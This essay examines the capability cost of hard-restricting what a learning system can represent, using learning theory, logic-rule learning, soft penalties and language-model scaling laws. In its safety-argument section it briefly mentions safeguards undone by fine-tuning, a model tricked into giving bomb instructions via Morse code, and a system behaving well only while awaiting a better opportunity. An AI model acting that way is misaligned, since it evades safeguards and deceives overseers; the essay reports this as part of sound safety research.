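# The capability cost of hard restricting what a learning system can represent

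## What is a hard restriction on a learning system, and why propose one for safety?

A machine learning system is a program whose behaviour comes from a training procedure, which adjusts the program until its outputs fit example data. A *hard restriction* on such a system is a limit that makes some functions, knowledge or actions unavailable to it, however useful they would be. Engineers have used restrictions for decades, mostly to help systems learn from small amounts of data. Some researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, propose them because a system that lacks a dangerous ability cannot use it, whoever gives the instructions. But the missing ability may also have been useful, and a developer who accepts the restriction may be at a disadvantage against competitors who don't.

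### Training as a search

Suppose an engineer brakes a car from ten different speeds, measures how far it rolls each time, and wants a rule that predicts the stopping distance at other speeds. The engineer could consider only straight lines, $y = a + bx$, where $x$ is the speed and $y$ the distance. Each choice of $a$ and $b$ gives a different line, and training searches these lines for the one closest to the ten points. All these lines together form the *hypothesis class*, the set of all functions the system could end up computing, whatever data it receives. Training reduces a number called the *loss*, which here could be the average squared gap between the line and the points. For a language model, the loss measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of text.

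The engineer picks the class before the data arrive, and the choice matters a lot. Stopping distance grows roughly with the square of speed. Measure both as fractions of their values at top speed, and the true curve is $y = x^2$ between 0 and 1. With test speeds spread evenly over that range, the line with the smallest average squared gap is $y = x - 1/6$. At top speed its prediction falls short by a sixth of the true distance, and for a parked car it predicts a negative one. Ten thousand more test runs would not help, because no line bends. (Learning theory calls this leftover *approximation error*.)

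Suppose the engineer now allows every polynomial up to the ninth power. This class contains the true curve, but it also contains a curve that passes exactly through all ten points, measurement errors included, and may swing about between them. That curve has zero training loss, but its predictions can be terrible. This failure is called overfitting. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) gives an extreme example, a rule for judging papayas that repeats the recorded label for any papaya in the training data and predicts "not tasty" for all others. The rule makes no mistakes on the training data but is wrong about half the time on new papayas. The book's remedy is to restrict the class in advance, ideally using prior knowledge of the problem. A smaller class protects better against overfitting, but it makes the learner depend more on the developer's assumptions.

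There is a gentler remedy. A *soft preference* is a training pressure that favours some solutions but lets the data override it. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, keeps the high-order polynomial and adds a penalty to the loss:

$$\text{loss} = \text{misfit to the data} + \sum_j \gamma^j w_j^2, \qquad \gamma > 1,$$

where $w_j$ is the coefficient on $x^j$. Because $\gamma$ is greater than 1, a coefficient on a high power costs more than an equal one on a low power. If the points lie on a line, the cheapest solution is the line. If they bend, and there are enough of them, the misfit of a straight line outweighs the penalty on $w_2$ and the fitted curve bends too. No polynomial in the class is out of reach. Wilson argues that, for the purpose of predicting well, hard limits are unnecessary and arguably undesirable. Neural networks get similar treatment: *Softly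 Induced Functional Simplicity* (2026) gives as a standard example weight decay, a penalty on large weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network.

A learner must either restrict the rules it can represent or prefer some of them over others. *The Bias Involved in Version-Space Learning*, from an AI textbook, considers a learner that admits every possible yes-or-no rule and prefers none of them. Such a learner can conclude nothing about a case it has not seen. A real network's fixed design always puts some limit on the class of functions it can represent. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) points out that in large networks, this limit does less to shape what the network learns than the soft constraints inside it. A hard restriction for safety is an additional limit, which the developer imposes by starting with a class wide enough for a huge range of tasks and deliberately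 removing part of it.

For systems that act, the matching idea is the *policy class*. A policy is a rule that takes the state of the world and returns an action, or the probability of each action. The policy class is the set of all policies a system could end up following. *Revisiting Policy Gradients for Restricted Policy Classes* (DeWeese and Qu, 2026) uses a toy world with two states, left and right, and a controller that can go to either state from either one. The policy class contains only policies that choose "right" with the same probability in both states, as if the controller could not detect which state it was in. This excludes even a rule as simple as "stay where you are".

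### Four places to put a restriction

Developers can restrict the form of the function, the training data, the internal representation, or the outputs and actions.

Convolutional networks, a standard design for image recognition, restrict the form of the function. Wilson describes building one by starting from a general network, removing connections so that each unit responds only to a small patch of the image, and forcing units at different positions to share the same weights. The resulting layers cannot learn to treat a pattern in the corner differently from the same pattern in the centre, even if doing so would fit the data better.

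*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) is a direct example of restricting the training data. It removed documents on dual-use biology (biology with both peaceful and harmful uses) from a large body of text and trained language models from scratch on the rest. This does not change the hypothesis class, because some setting of the weights would still encode the missing biology, but the remaining data do not lead training to it. The filtering therefore restricts what the system knows, and anyone who can supply the missing documents can weaken that restriction.

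The internal representation is a less obvious target. Two networks with different weights can compute the same function, but people may be able to follow only one of them. *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy, 2020) allows for this by treating the class as a set of representations, only some of which count as interpretable. Developers of weight-sparse language models apply the idea by forcing most of the weights to zero so that people can trace the remaining connections.

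Lastly, a developer can leave the network unchanged and restrict its outputs. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) describes an autonomous system whose chosen action or trajectory must satisfy rules such as collision avoidance or a minimum stopping distance. *Optimizing over a Restricted Policy Class in Markov Decision Processes* (Banijamali, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues, 2018) describes a stricter version, in which the system may choose only among mixtures of policies that people already know to be reasonably good or safe.

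Designers can often pursue the same aim with either a hard restriction or a soft preference. In research on fair prediction, *Disciplining Deliberation* (Fazelpour, 2024) lists constraints that the optimiser has to satisfy, penalty terms in the loss, and adjustments to the decision thresholds after training. A penalty is a soft preference if enough data can outweigh it, even if its designers hoped it would act as a hard restriction.

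### The safety argument

Developers usually try to make a system safe instead by training it on everything they can get and then training it further to behave well. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that scientists still largely cannot say what coherent goals, if any, today's systems have, so alignment research in practice aims at "ensuring that AI behaves as intended". Jain and colleagues, quoted by O'Brien and colleagues, found that fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) typically adds a thin "wrapper" over a model's abilities and rarely changes the abilities themselves. O'Brien and colleagues report that outsiders who can download a model's weights can consistently undo existing safeguards within several hundred steps of further training. Ordinary users can also get around safeguards by changing how they word a request.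 *The Singapore Consensus* mentions a system that consistently gave bomb-making instructions to people who asked in Morse code, a flaw discovered only after release.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. One kind, an *inability* argument, is that the system could not cause one in any realistic setting, even on unmonitored servers with plenty of computing power. Another kind, a *trustworthiness* argument, is that the system will not cause one, even though it could. Trustworthiness is harder to support than inability because evaluators have to show that good behaviour will carry over to conditions they did not test and rare inputs they never thought of. They also have to rule out that the system is behaving well only while it waits for a better opportunity.

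Clymer and colleagues expect developers to rely at first mostly on the argument that their systems are unable to cause serious harm, and to lose that option as systems grow more powerful. A hard restriction can be read as an attempt to keep the option open by removing a dangerous ability on purpose, rather than hoping the next model lacks it. The strength of the resulting argument depends on where the restriction is applied. The claim that a system cannot use what it cannot represent holds strictly only when the function is missing from the class of functions the system can represent. Data filtering supports a weaker claim, that the system has not learned something and would need outside help to get it. An output check leaves the ability in place. It supports what Clymer and colleagues call a *control* argument, that the system can do no serious harm given the measures around it, and the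 strength of that argument depends on how reliable the check is.

Another reason to restrict a system is that a smaller class is easier to inspect and to prove things about. Suppose a regulator wants to be sure that the predicted stopping distance never falls as speed rises. For a straight line, the regulator only has to check that $b$ is not negative. For a ninth-power polynomial, the regulator has to check the slope over the whole range, which is more work but feasible. There is no comparable check for a network with billions of weights that reads camera images, and even stating the property in terms of pixels is hard. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) lists what a full guarantee would require: a model of the relevant part of the world, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that connects the two. The verifier has less to check when the system can behave in fewer ways.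 However, the straight line, which is the easiest to check, predicts a stopping distance that is a sixth too short at top speed.

### The alignment tax and three kinds of cost

The *alignment tax* is the extra money, extra time or lost capability that comes from building the safer system instead of the less safe one. The Alignment Forum's *Alignment Tax* describes two extremes. With no tax, nobody has a reason to deploy the unsafe version, while with the maximum tax, the safe version does nothing useful, so the only choices are an unsafe system or none. Everyone expects the actual tax to be somewhere in between. The entry credits the alignment researcher Paul Christiano with distinguishing two responses, which are getting companies and governments to bear the tax and doing research to reduce it.

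The usefulness of a hard restriction depends largely on how much capability it sacrifices. A restricted system in a laboratory does not protect anyone from an unrestricted one in use elsewhere, so the restriction helps only if people are willing to build the restricted system when an unrestricted one is available.

Training for good behaviour sets a standard that a hard restriction may struggle to meet, because its alignment tax has sometimes been negative, meaning that the training made the system more useful. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* gives the example of InstructGPT, a family of language models that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. Human evaluators significantly preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the plain GPT-3 model with 175 billion, and most customers wanted the better-behaved model because it was more helpful. A hard restriction can make up for the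 capability it removes when data are scarce, because it prevents overfitting. It is much less clear what would make up for that loss when data are abundant.

That essay divides the tax into lost performance, development expense and delay before deployment. *Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo, 2020) had already distinguished performance, cost and date in a similar way. Both describe the tax as a customer or a rival would see it. To judge a restriction, it is more useful to ask how it causes the loss. The three main ways are by lowering the best performance the system can reach, increasing the computing power it needs, and reducing the range of tasks it can be used for.

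A lower ceiling means that the best function in the restricted class is worse than the best one outside it, so neither more data nor more computing power closes the gap. The straight line has this problem. *Policy Learning with Network-Shaping Assignments* (2026) defines the cost of restricting a policy class as the value of the best unrestricted policy minus the value of the best policy in the class. In the two-state world, suppose that moving carries a penalty of 2, staying carries none, and the controller starts on the right 40% of the time. An unrestricted controller stays put and incurs no penalty. A controller that has to use the same odds in both states does best by always going left, which gives an average penalty of 0.8.

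Some restrictions do not lower the best performance a system can reach. Fazelpour counts a model as accurate if its loss is within a small margin of the best, so a constraint counts as reducing accuracy only if no accurate model satisfies it. Often many different models are about equally accurate, and one of them may satisfy the constraint. How much a restriction reduces accuracy depends on the task as well as the restriction.

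Even when a restriction leaves the best achievable performance unchanged, the restricted system may need more computing power to reach it. In DeWeese and Qu's own version of the two-state world, each step spent staying on the left costs 1, staying on the right remains free, and each step's cost is given 0.8 times the weight of the step before. The best policy is now "always go right", which the restricted class contains. It costs 1.2 on average, against 5.4 for "always go left". Yet a standard method that improves the policy in small steps can get stuck at "always go left". From the left state, going right once and then going left from then on costs 6.8, while staying put costs 5, so each small change appears to make the policy worse. DeWeese and Qu propose testing a change over several steps at a time. Dziugaite and colleagues describe a related difficulty in which finding a simple logical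 formula that explains the data is computationally intractable, although finding a larger, less readable one is not.

This kind of cost has a natural unit, the *compute multiplier*: how many times more computing power the restricted system needs to match an unrestricted one. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* proposes a similar measure for models already in use. If the safer model has to produce two answers to every question and keep the better one, the tax is 100%, a multiplier of 2. If it needs four answers on a tenth of its tasks and one on the rest, the tax is 30%. (The essay has 40%, which counts the first answer as an extra.)

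The remaining capability cost is in tasks the system can no longer do at all. A model that never saw any virology might draft contracts as well as its rivals but be useless to a vaccine laboratory, and an average over many benchmarks could hide the difference. OpenAI launched its image generator DALL·E 2 with cautious safety measures that made it harder to use for some legitimate purposes. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* counts this as a performance tax, although the rest of the product remained usable. How much a developer loses depends heavily on its customers. The missing virology may not matter to a developer that sells to law firms, but it removes the main reason a drug company would buy the model.

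## What does learning theory say a restriction costs?

Statistical learning theory studies how well a system trained on a limited set of examples will do on new ones. It splits the system's error into a part that comes from the hypothesis class, which is the set of functions the system can learn, and a part that comes from having too little data. Narrowing the class can never reduce the first part but often reduces the second, so a restricted system can do better or worse than an unrestricted one.

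### Splitting the error

Dziugaite and colleagues analyze the effect of requiring a system to use only models people can interpret. They suppose that someone has sorted the members of a general class $\mathcal{H}$ into interpretable and uninterpretable without looking at the training data, and that training may choose only from the interpretable subset $\mathcal{H}_I$. They don't try to define interpretability. Most of their reasoning depends only on $\mathcal{H}_I$ being a subset, so it also applies to a subset that a developer picks for safety.

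The task is to give yes-or-no answers, such as whether a medical scan shows disease. The *risk* $R(h)$ of a function $h$ is the probability that it mislabels a new example from the same source as the training data. Training picks the function that makes the fewest mistakes on $m$ training examples. Call that function $\hat h$. Its risk is

$$R(\hat h) = \underbrace{\min_{h \in \mathcal{H}} R(h)}_{\text{approximation error}} + \underbrace{R(\hat h) - \min_{h \in \mathcal{H}} R(h)}_{\text{estimation error}}.$$

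The equation always holds because it adds and subtracts the same quantity. Approximation error is the risk of the best function in the class. It includes unavoidable mistakes, such as those that occur when a sick patient and a healthy one have identical scans. Estimation error is the extra risk incurred when the training examples lead the system to a function other than the best one in the class.

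Every function in $\mathcal{H}_I$ is also in $\mathcal{H}$, so the best function in $\mathcal{H}$ is at least as good as the best in $\mathcal{H}_I$. A restriction therefore never lowers approximation error, and it leaves the error unchanged if $\mathcal{H}_I$ contains the best function in $\mathcal{H}$ or another equally good one.

The effect on estimation error takes one more step. Let $\hat R(h)$ be the share of training examples that $h$ gets wrong, and let $G$ be the largest gap between $\hat R(h)$ and $R(h)$ for any function in the class. Dziugaite and colleagues call this the worst-case generalization error. The true risk of $\hat h$ is at most $G$ above its training error. Its training error is no higher than that of the best function, $h^*$, because training picked the lowest. And the training error of $h^*$ is at most $G$ above its own true risk. Together these give

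$$R(\hat h) \le R(h^*) + 2G.$$

If every function's training error is within 0.02 of its true error, then choosing the function with the lowest training error gives a true error at most 0.04 above the best in the class. A restricted class contains only some of the full class's functions, so its largest gap between training and true error, $G$, is no larger than the full class's.

The size of $G$ depends on how flexible the class is. The usual measure of flexibility is the *VC dimension*, the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. *Understanding Machine Learning* computes it for rules that call a papaya tasty if its colour and hardness fall inside some rectangle. If four papayas form a diamond when plotted by colour and hardness, the rules can produce all 16 labellings, because some rectangle picks out each subset. No set of five papayas can be labelled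 in every way, because a rectangle that contains the leftmost, rightmost, highest and lowest points also contains the fifth, so no rule can reject the fifth alone. The VC dimension is therefore 4, which is also the number of values needed to specify a rectangle. The VC dimension often equals the number of adjustable values, but the book gives a family of wave-shaped rules with one adjustable value and an infinite VC dimension.

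For a class of VC dimension $d$, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$G \le \text{constant} \times \sqrt{\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{m}}.$$

A hundred times more data makes this bound about ten times smaller. If $d$ is infinite, there is no such guarantee. The book's no-free-lunch theorem shows how learning can fail. For any learning method and any number of examples up to half the number of possible inputs, there is a task that some function solves perfectly but on which the method has at least a one-in-seven chance of getting an eighth or more of new cases wrong. The proof uses a set of $2m$ inputs that the class can label in every way. After $m$ examples, the method has no information about the labels of at least half of these inputs.

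### How the amount of data decides the winner

Suppose a restricted class has an approximation error of 0.05 and an estimation error of $10/\sqrt{m}$. A general class contains a perfect function, so its approximation error is zero, but its estimation error is $100/\sqrt{m}$. With constants ignored, these figures correspond to VC dimensions of 100 and 10,000. If we treat the bounds as the actual errors, the totals are:

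| Training examples | Restricted class | General class |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.082 | 0.316 |
| 1 million | 0.060 | 0.100 |
| 3.24 million | 0.056 | 0.056 |
| 100 million | 0.051 | 0.010 |

The two systems' error rates are equal when $0.05 + 10/\sqrt{m} = 100/\sqrt{m}$, which gives $\sqrt{m} = 90/0.05 = 1{,}800$ and $m = 3.24$ million examples. At 100 million examples, the restricted system makes about five times as many mistakes as the general one, and more data will never bring its error rate below 0.05.

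The crossing point is very sensitive to how much the restriction removes. With an approximation error of 0.005 instead of 0.05, it moves from 3.24 million examples to 324 million. With an approximation error of zero, the general class never catches up. A developer with plenty of data should therefore care much more about whether the restriction excludes good functions than about how many functions it excludes. (Real systems don't follow these square-root curves exactly, and researchers describe them with scaling laws, formulas fitted to measured losses.)

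This also explains a disagreement about whether interpretable models are less accurate. Dziugaite and colleagues quote Caruana and colleagues, who wrote of healthcare that "a tradeoff must be made between accuracy and intelligibility". They also cite Rudin, who gives examples of interpretable models that match or beat opaque ones. Both can be right, because the result depends on the amount of data and on what the class of interpretable models leaves out.

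The example treated the bounds as actual errors, but real estimation errors can behave differently. Dziugaite and colleagues point out that when a class contains a nearly perfect function, its estimation error can shrink like $d/m$, which is faster than $\sqrt{d/m}$. Suppose the general class has the fast rate and the restricted class the slow one, with the same two VC dimensions as before and constants again ignored. Both have an estimation error of 0.01 at a million examples, but at four million the general class is at 0.0025 and the restricted class at 0.005. By excluding the nearly perfect function, the restriction has increased the estimation error as well, even though the smaller class has the better worst-case guarantee.

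The VC bound can also greatly overestimate how much data a general class needs. In experiments that Wilson discusses, Zhang and colleagues showed that networks that classify images well can also fit images with random labels. VC dimension gives no useful guarantee for a class that flexible, yet these networks do well on new images. A general class that needs less data than its bound suggests can overtake the restricted class well before 3.24 million examples.

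### When the allowed function is hard to find

We have assumed so far that training finds the function with the fewest training mistakes, but in practice it may run out of computing time first. Dziugaite and colleagues call the resulting shortfall *optimization error*, and a restriction can increase it even when the best function is still allowed. Their example, which they take from *Understanding Machine Learning*, is a type of logical rule called a 3-term disjunctive normal form (DNF) formula.

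Such a rule has three terms joined by "or", and each term is a list of conditions joined by "and". For instance, a door might open if

(badge and PIN) or (guard and guest) or (alarm and exit),

meaning a valid badge with the right PIN, a guard with a registered guest, or a fire alarm with a clear exit. A person can read the rule and check it. The learner sees examples of situations in which the door should or should not open, and has to find a rule of this form that fits them.

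Pitt and Valiant proved in *Computational Limitations on Learning from Examples* (1988) that no algorithm can do this quickly for every such rule and every source of examples, unless RP = NP. "Quickly" means in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. RP is the class of yes-or-no problems that a randomised algorithm can solve quickly, where the algorithm may wrongly answer "no" but never wrongly answers "yes". Complexity theorists generally assume that the two classes differ.

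The proof turns a hard colouring puzzle into a learning task. The puzzle is to colour a set of points with three colours so that no line joins two points of the same colour. Each point gets its own yes-or-no condition and an example labelled "yes" in which only that condition is false. Each line gets an example labelled "no" in which only the conditions of its two endpoints are false. A valid colouring then gives a three-term rule that fits all the examples. The term for red requires the condition of every point that isn't red, and the other two terms work the same way. A red point's "yes" example satisfies the red term, while a line's "no" example could satisfy it only if both endpoints were red. Pitt and Valiant show that, conversely, any three-term rule that fits the examples gives a valid colouring. A fast learner for three-term rules would therefore provide a fast way to solve the colouring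 puzzle and every other problem in NP.

Allowing slightly longer rules may not help. For rules with four terms, the problem stays hard even if the learner may answer with five.

The same functions become learnable in a different form. Pick one condition from each of the three terms and join them with "or", for example (badge or guard or alarm). Do this for every possible choice, which here gives $2 \times 2 \times 2 = 8$ clauses, and join all the clauses with "and":

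$$(a_1 \land a_2) \lor (b_1 \land b_2) \lor (c_1 \land c_2) \;=\; \bigwedge_{i,j,k \in \{1,2\}} (a_i \lor b_j \lor c_k).$$

Here $a_1$ and $a_2$ stand for badge and PIN, $b_1$ and $b_2$ for guard and guest, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ for alarm and exit. $\land$ means "and", $\lor$ means "or", and the large $\bigwedge$ means "and" over all eight choices. The two sides always have the same truth value. If badge and PIN both hold, every clause is true, because every clause contains one of them. If none of the three terms holds, each contains a false condition, and the clause made of one false condition from each term is false.

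Learning is now easy because $n$ conditions and their negations form only $(2n)^3$ possible triples, or 8 million when $n$ is 100. The learner starts with all of them and deletes every triple that is false in some example where the door should open. It then joins the remaining triples with "and" to form the learned rule. Trying every three-term formula instead could mean checking up to $3^{300}$ formulas with 100 conditions, a 144-digit number.

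The faster method may produce a rule with thousands or millions of clauses, which nobody could read. It also needs more data, since the number of examples guaranteed to suffice grows with $n^3$ instead of $n$. In this example, requiring the readable form reduces the data needed but increases computing time. Learning the clauses first and then converting them into an accurate three-term rule doesn't avoid this problem, because a fast, general conversion method would itself be a fast way to learn three-term rules, which the hardness result rules out.

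The unreadable rule never opens the door wrongly, provided the true rule has three terms and the examples are labelled correctly. The learner never deletes a clause of the true rule, because those clauses hold in every case where the door should open. The learned rule is therefore at least as strict as the true one. Pitt and Valiant study this kind of one-sided learning for applications in which one type of mistake would be catastrophic. The guarantee comes from the rule's form and the way the learner searches, and it holds even though no person could follow the rule.

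It is uncertain how far the hardness result applies to real interpretability work. The result shows that there are sets of examples on which every fast learner fails, but Pitt and Valiant say that naturally occurring examples may be easier.

### The case for soft preferences

Wilson argues that developers don't need to choose a class based on how much data they expect to have, although the table above suggests they do. The penalised polynomial described earlier stays simple on little data and becomes more complex when additional data warrant it. Wilson compared second-order, fifteenth-order and penalised fifteenth-order polynomials on three problems of varying complexity, with training sets of different sizes. Averaged over 100 fits, the penalised version performed at least as well as the other two in every case.

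Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024) tried the same idea on image recognition in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*. GoogLeNet, a small network, does better on the small CIFAR image collections, while ViT-B/16, a larger network, does better on the much larger ImageNet. They trained both and took a weighted average of their outputs, with weight $c$ on the larger network and a penalty proportional to $c^2$. The combination did well on both small and large collections. Such a learner roughly matches whichever column of the table is lower.

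*Understanding Machine Learning* gives a theoretical estimate of how much extra data this flexibility requires. Suppose the $n$th class in a series has VC dimension $n$, and the learner searches all the classes with a preference for the early ones. If it knew in advance that the $n$th class was the right one, it would need a number of examples roughly proportional to $n$. Without that knowledge, it needs additional examples in proportion to $2\log(2n)$, which is about 10% more data for $n = 100$. The learner also can't tell in advance how many examples will be enough, because that depends on which class contains the best function.

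Wilson's more general argument rests on the *countable-hypothesis bound*. It covers any class whose functions can be put in a numbered list, even an infinite one, and this includes everything a computer program can express. Before seeing the data, someone gives each function $h$ a weight $P(h)$, with the weights adding up to at most 1. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every function in the class satisfies

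$$R(h) - \hat R(h) \le \Delta\sqrt{\frac{k_h + k_\delta}{2m}}, \qquad k_h = \ln\frac{1}{P(h)}, \quad k_\delta = \ln\frac{1}{\delta}.$$

$R(h)$ is the expected loss on new data, $\hat R(h)$ is the average loss on the $m$ training examples, and $\Delta$ is the difference between the largest and smallest possible loss on one example (1 if the loss just counts mistakes). The term $k_h$ grows as the weight given to $h$ gets smaller, and $k_\delta$ grows as we require more confidence in the bound. The bound doesn't depend on the size of the class, so adding a billion unlikely functions doesn't change the guarantee for a likely one whose weight stays the same.

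Goldblum and colleagues use the bound to ask whether a developer who tries 100 million models on the same 20,000 test examples, and keeps the best, would be fooled by luck. Each model gets a weight of $10^{-8}$. With 99% confidence, the formula puts the gap between measured and true error at no more than 2.4 percentage points. (They give 3.4, which is also valid but looser.)

Wilson favours giving each function a weight that halves with every extra bit needed to describe it. With a million examples and 99% confidence, the gap between error on the training data and error on new data is then at most 0.6 percentage points for a function with a 100-bit description, and at most 5.9 for one with a 10,000-bit description. Both functions can belong to the same class, so the learner gets the looser bound only if it chooses the more complex one. This approach can also work for large networks, because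 some compress well after training. Wilson reports that Lotfi and colleagues used it to prove, with 95% confidence, that a network with millions of parameters has an error rate of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10.

The bound holds for any weights chosen before the data arrive, but it is useful only if the functions that fit the data have high weights. *Understanding Machine Learning* points out that the choice of description language is arbitrary, and that a function that takes 3 symbols to describe in one language could take 100,000 in another. Goldblum and colleagues offer evidence that real data and neural networks are both biased towards simplicity. For example, untrained GPT-2 language models with random parameters produced simple, repetitive sequences far more often than complex ones. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) agrees that a flexible class is not enough,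 since even histograms can approximate any function, and that the learner also needs a broad bias towards simple explanations. But it leaves open whether networks are biased towards all short programs. If they aren't, a well-chosen hard restriction may still improve prediction where their built-in biases are poor.

### What a soft preference doesn't guarantee

Wilson's argument about prediction is persuasive, but the safety case for restricting a system depends on knowing what the system will not do, and a soft preference doesn't establish that. The countable-hypothesis bound limits average error on data like the training data, but it doesn't determine which function training will find or where that function will make mistakes. Suppose the bound shows that a system handles at least 99% of requests correctly, and one request in a thousand asks for help with a weapon. The system could respond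 wrongly to all of those requests and still be well within the bound.

A soft preference also weakens as data accumulate, because Wilson's loss adds up the misfit over all the examples but counts the penalty only once. Suppose a developer makes an unwanted function $2^{1000}$ times less likely in advance than the intended one. If the unwanted function gives the right answer about 0.07% more probability on each example, an advantage of a thousandth of a bit, a million examples cancel the difference. This is useful for prediction, because the data should be able to correct a mistaken preference, but it is a weakness when an ability that developers want to keep out also helps the system predict its training data.

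*Tree-Preconditioned Differentiable Optimization and Axioms as Layers* (2026) hypothesizes that a model trained with a penalty for breaking a rule learns to obey the rule on its training data but not in regions it has never seen. It proposes instead a final layer that moves every output to the nearest one the rule allows, so that the model cannot break the rule on any input. The test it sets up to compare the two favours the hard version, because a "teacher" network generates the correct answers, all of which already obey the rule. The restriction therefore has no approximation error in this test, which a developer can't usually count on.

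The regulator requires that the predicted stopping distance never fall as speed rises. A penalised ninth-order polynomial will probably meet this requirement if the data do, but the engineer can't be sure without checking the fitted curve. The engineer could instead forbid negative coefficients on every power of $x$, so that every curve in the restricted class rises or stays flat at all speeds, whatever the training data. The class still includes the true curve, $y = x^2$, so the restriction adds no approximation error.

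But suppose the engineer applies the same restriction to a quantity that follows $y = 2x - x^2$, which climbs quickly at first and levels off at top speed. This curve never falls either, so it meets the regulator's requirement, but the restriction excludes it because it has a negative coefficient. The best curve left in the class is the straight line $y = x + 1/6$, which is wrong by a sixth of the full range at both ends. The engineer could avoid most of this error by restricting the slope directly instead of the coefficients, but that condition is harder to enforce during training.

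## How does the cost change as data and computing power grow?

Learning theorists usually fix the hypothesis class and study the effect of more data. Developers of large AI systems increase both model size and data, so a restricted system has to keep up with unrestricted rivals that are growing in both ways. To match them, it may need a constant multiple of their computing power or a multiple that rises with scale, or no amount of computing power may be enough.

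### The scaling law

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted one formula to their losses:

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

$N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training tokens (words or pieces of words), and the other five letters on the right are fitted constants. The loss $L$ is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigned to the actual next token.

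$E$ is the loss of a perfect predictor, which is above zero because text is not fully predictable. $A/N^{\alpha}$ is the extra loss of the best possible model with $N$ parameters, and $B/D^{\beta}$ is the extra loss from training on limited text for a limited number of steps. Hoffmann and colleagues derived this form by treating all Transformers (the standard design for language models) with $N$ parameters as the hypothesis class. In the terms used earlier, $E + A/N^{\alpha}$ is the approximation error, and $B/D^{\beta}$ is the estimation error plus some optimization error. Increasing $N$ makes the class richer, so the approximation error falls towards $E$.

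The original constants were wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the data points from a published chart, refitted the formula, and traced the discrepancy to rounding and a fitting program that stopped too early. Their values are $E = 1.82$, $A = 482$, $\alpha = 0.35$, $B = 2{,}085$ and $\beta = 0.37$, whereas the original fit had $E = 1.69$ and $\beta = 0.28$. For Chinchilla, a model that Hoffmann and colleagues trained with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the corrected formula gives about 0.08 for the size term, 0.075 for the data term and 1.97 in total. This total corresponds to a typical probability of 14% for the correct next token, compared with 16% for a perfect predictor.

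Later work has also questioned the form of the law. Adding the two terms implies that extra data help a small model exactly as much as a large one. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found instead that increasing size and data together lowers the loss by more than the two separate gains. They raise the sum to a fitted power $k$:

$$L(N, D) = E + \left(\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\right)^{k}.$$

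On their own training runs, this cut the average error in predicting much larger runs from 5.2% to 0.7%, but on another collection of runs the error fell only from 2.5% to 2.3%. The terms keep their meaning, because with unlimited data, only $E$ and a term that depends on model size remain. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) report in *On the origin of neural scaling laws* that the two-variable formula often fits significantly worse than separate curves for size and data, and they recommend dropping it.

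For comparing two systems, it is simpler to work with computing power alone. Training takes about $6ND$ arithmetic operations. If a developer always divides its budget $C$ between size and data in the best way, the original law reduces to

$$L(C) = E + K\left(\frac{C}{C_0}\right)^{-\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{\alpha\beta}{\alpha+\beta},$$

where $C_0$ is any reference budget and $K$ is the loss above $E$ at that budget. The part above $E$ is called the *reducible loss*. The corrected constants give $\gamma \approx 0.18$, while Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured 0.093 with different data and a different way of splitting text into tokens. With $\gamma = 0.1$, halving the reducible loss takes about a thousand times more computing power.

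### Three patterns of cost

Suppose a general system has a reducible loss of $(C/C_0)^{-0.1}$. A restriction could change this curve in three ways:

- It could multiply the computing power needed by a constant, here 9.3, so that the reducible loss becomes $(C/9.3C_0)^{-0.1}$.
- It could lower the exponent, for example to give $1.195\,(C/C_0)^{-0.08}$.
- It could raise the floor, for example to give $(C/C_0)^{-0.1} + 0.2$.

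The table shows the compute multiplier in each case.

| General system's budget | Constant multiplier | Lower exponent | Raised floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| $C_0$ | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 1,000 $C_0$ | 9 | 52 | 163 |
| 1 million $C_0$ | 9 | 290 | 8 million |
| 10 million $C_0$ | 9 | 520 | no amount is enough |

The last column is calculated by finding how much computing power the restricted system needs to match the general system's reducible loss. At $C_0$ that loss is 1, so the restricted system's shrinking term has to fall to 0.8, which takes $0.8^{-10} \approx 9.3$ times the computing power. At a thousand times $C_0$ the general system's loss is 0.501, so the term has to fall to 0.301, which takes 163 times the general system's computing power. At a million times $C_0$ the loss is 0.251 and the term has to fall to 0.051. At ten million times $C_0$ the loss is 0.1995, which the restricted system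 cannot match because its floor is 0.2.

The difference in loss between these two systems is 0.2 at every budget, so a chart of their losses would not show the restricted system falling further behind. The multiplier grows because each further 0.01 reduction in the general system's loss takes more computing power than the last. With the constant multiplier, the difference in loss shrinks from 0.25 at $C_0$ to 0.06 at a million times $C_0$.

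A developer with a constant multiplier can stay level with a rival indefinitely by spending nine times as much. If it can only match the rival's spending, and both budgets grow at the same steady rate, it stays a fixed length of time behind. With the lower exponent, the developer must increase its budget about eighteenfold for every tenfold increase in the rival's. It can still catch up in principle, but the multiple of the rival's spending it needs rises every year that the rival keeps scaling. With the raised floor, the rival eventually reaches a level of performance that the restricted system can never match.

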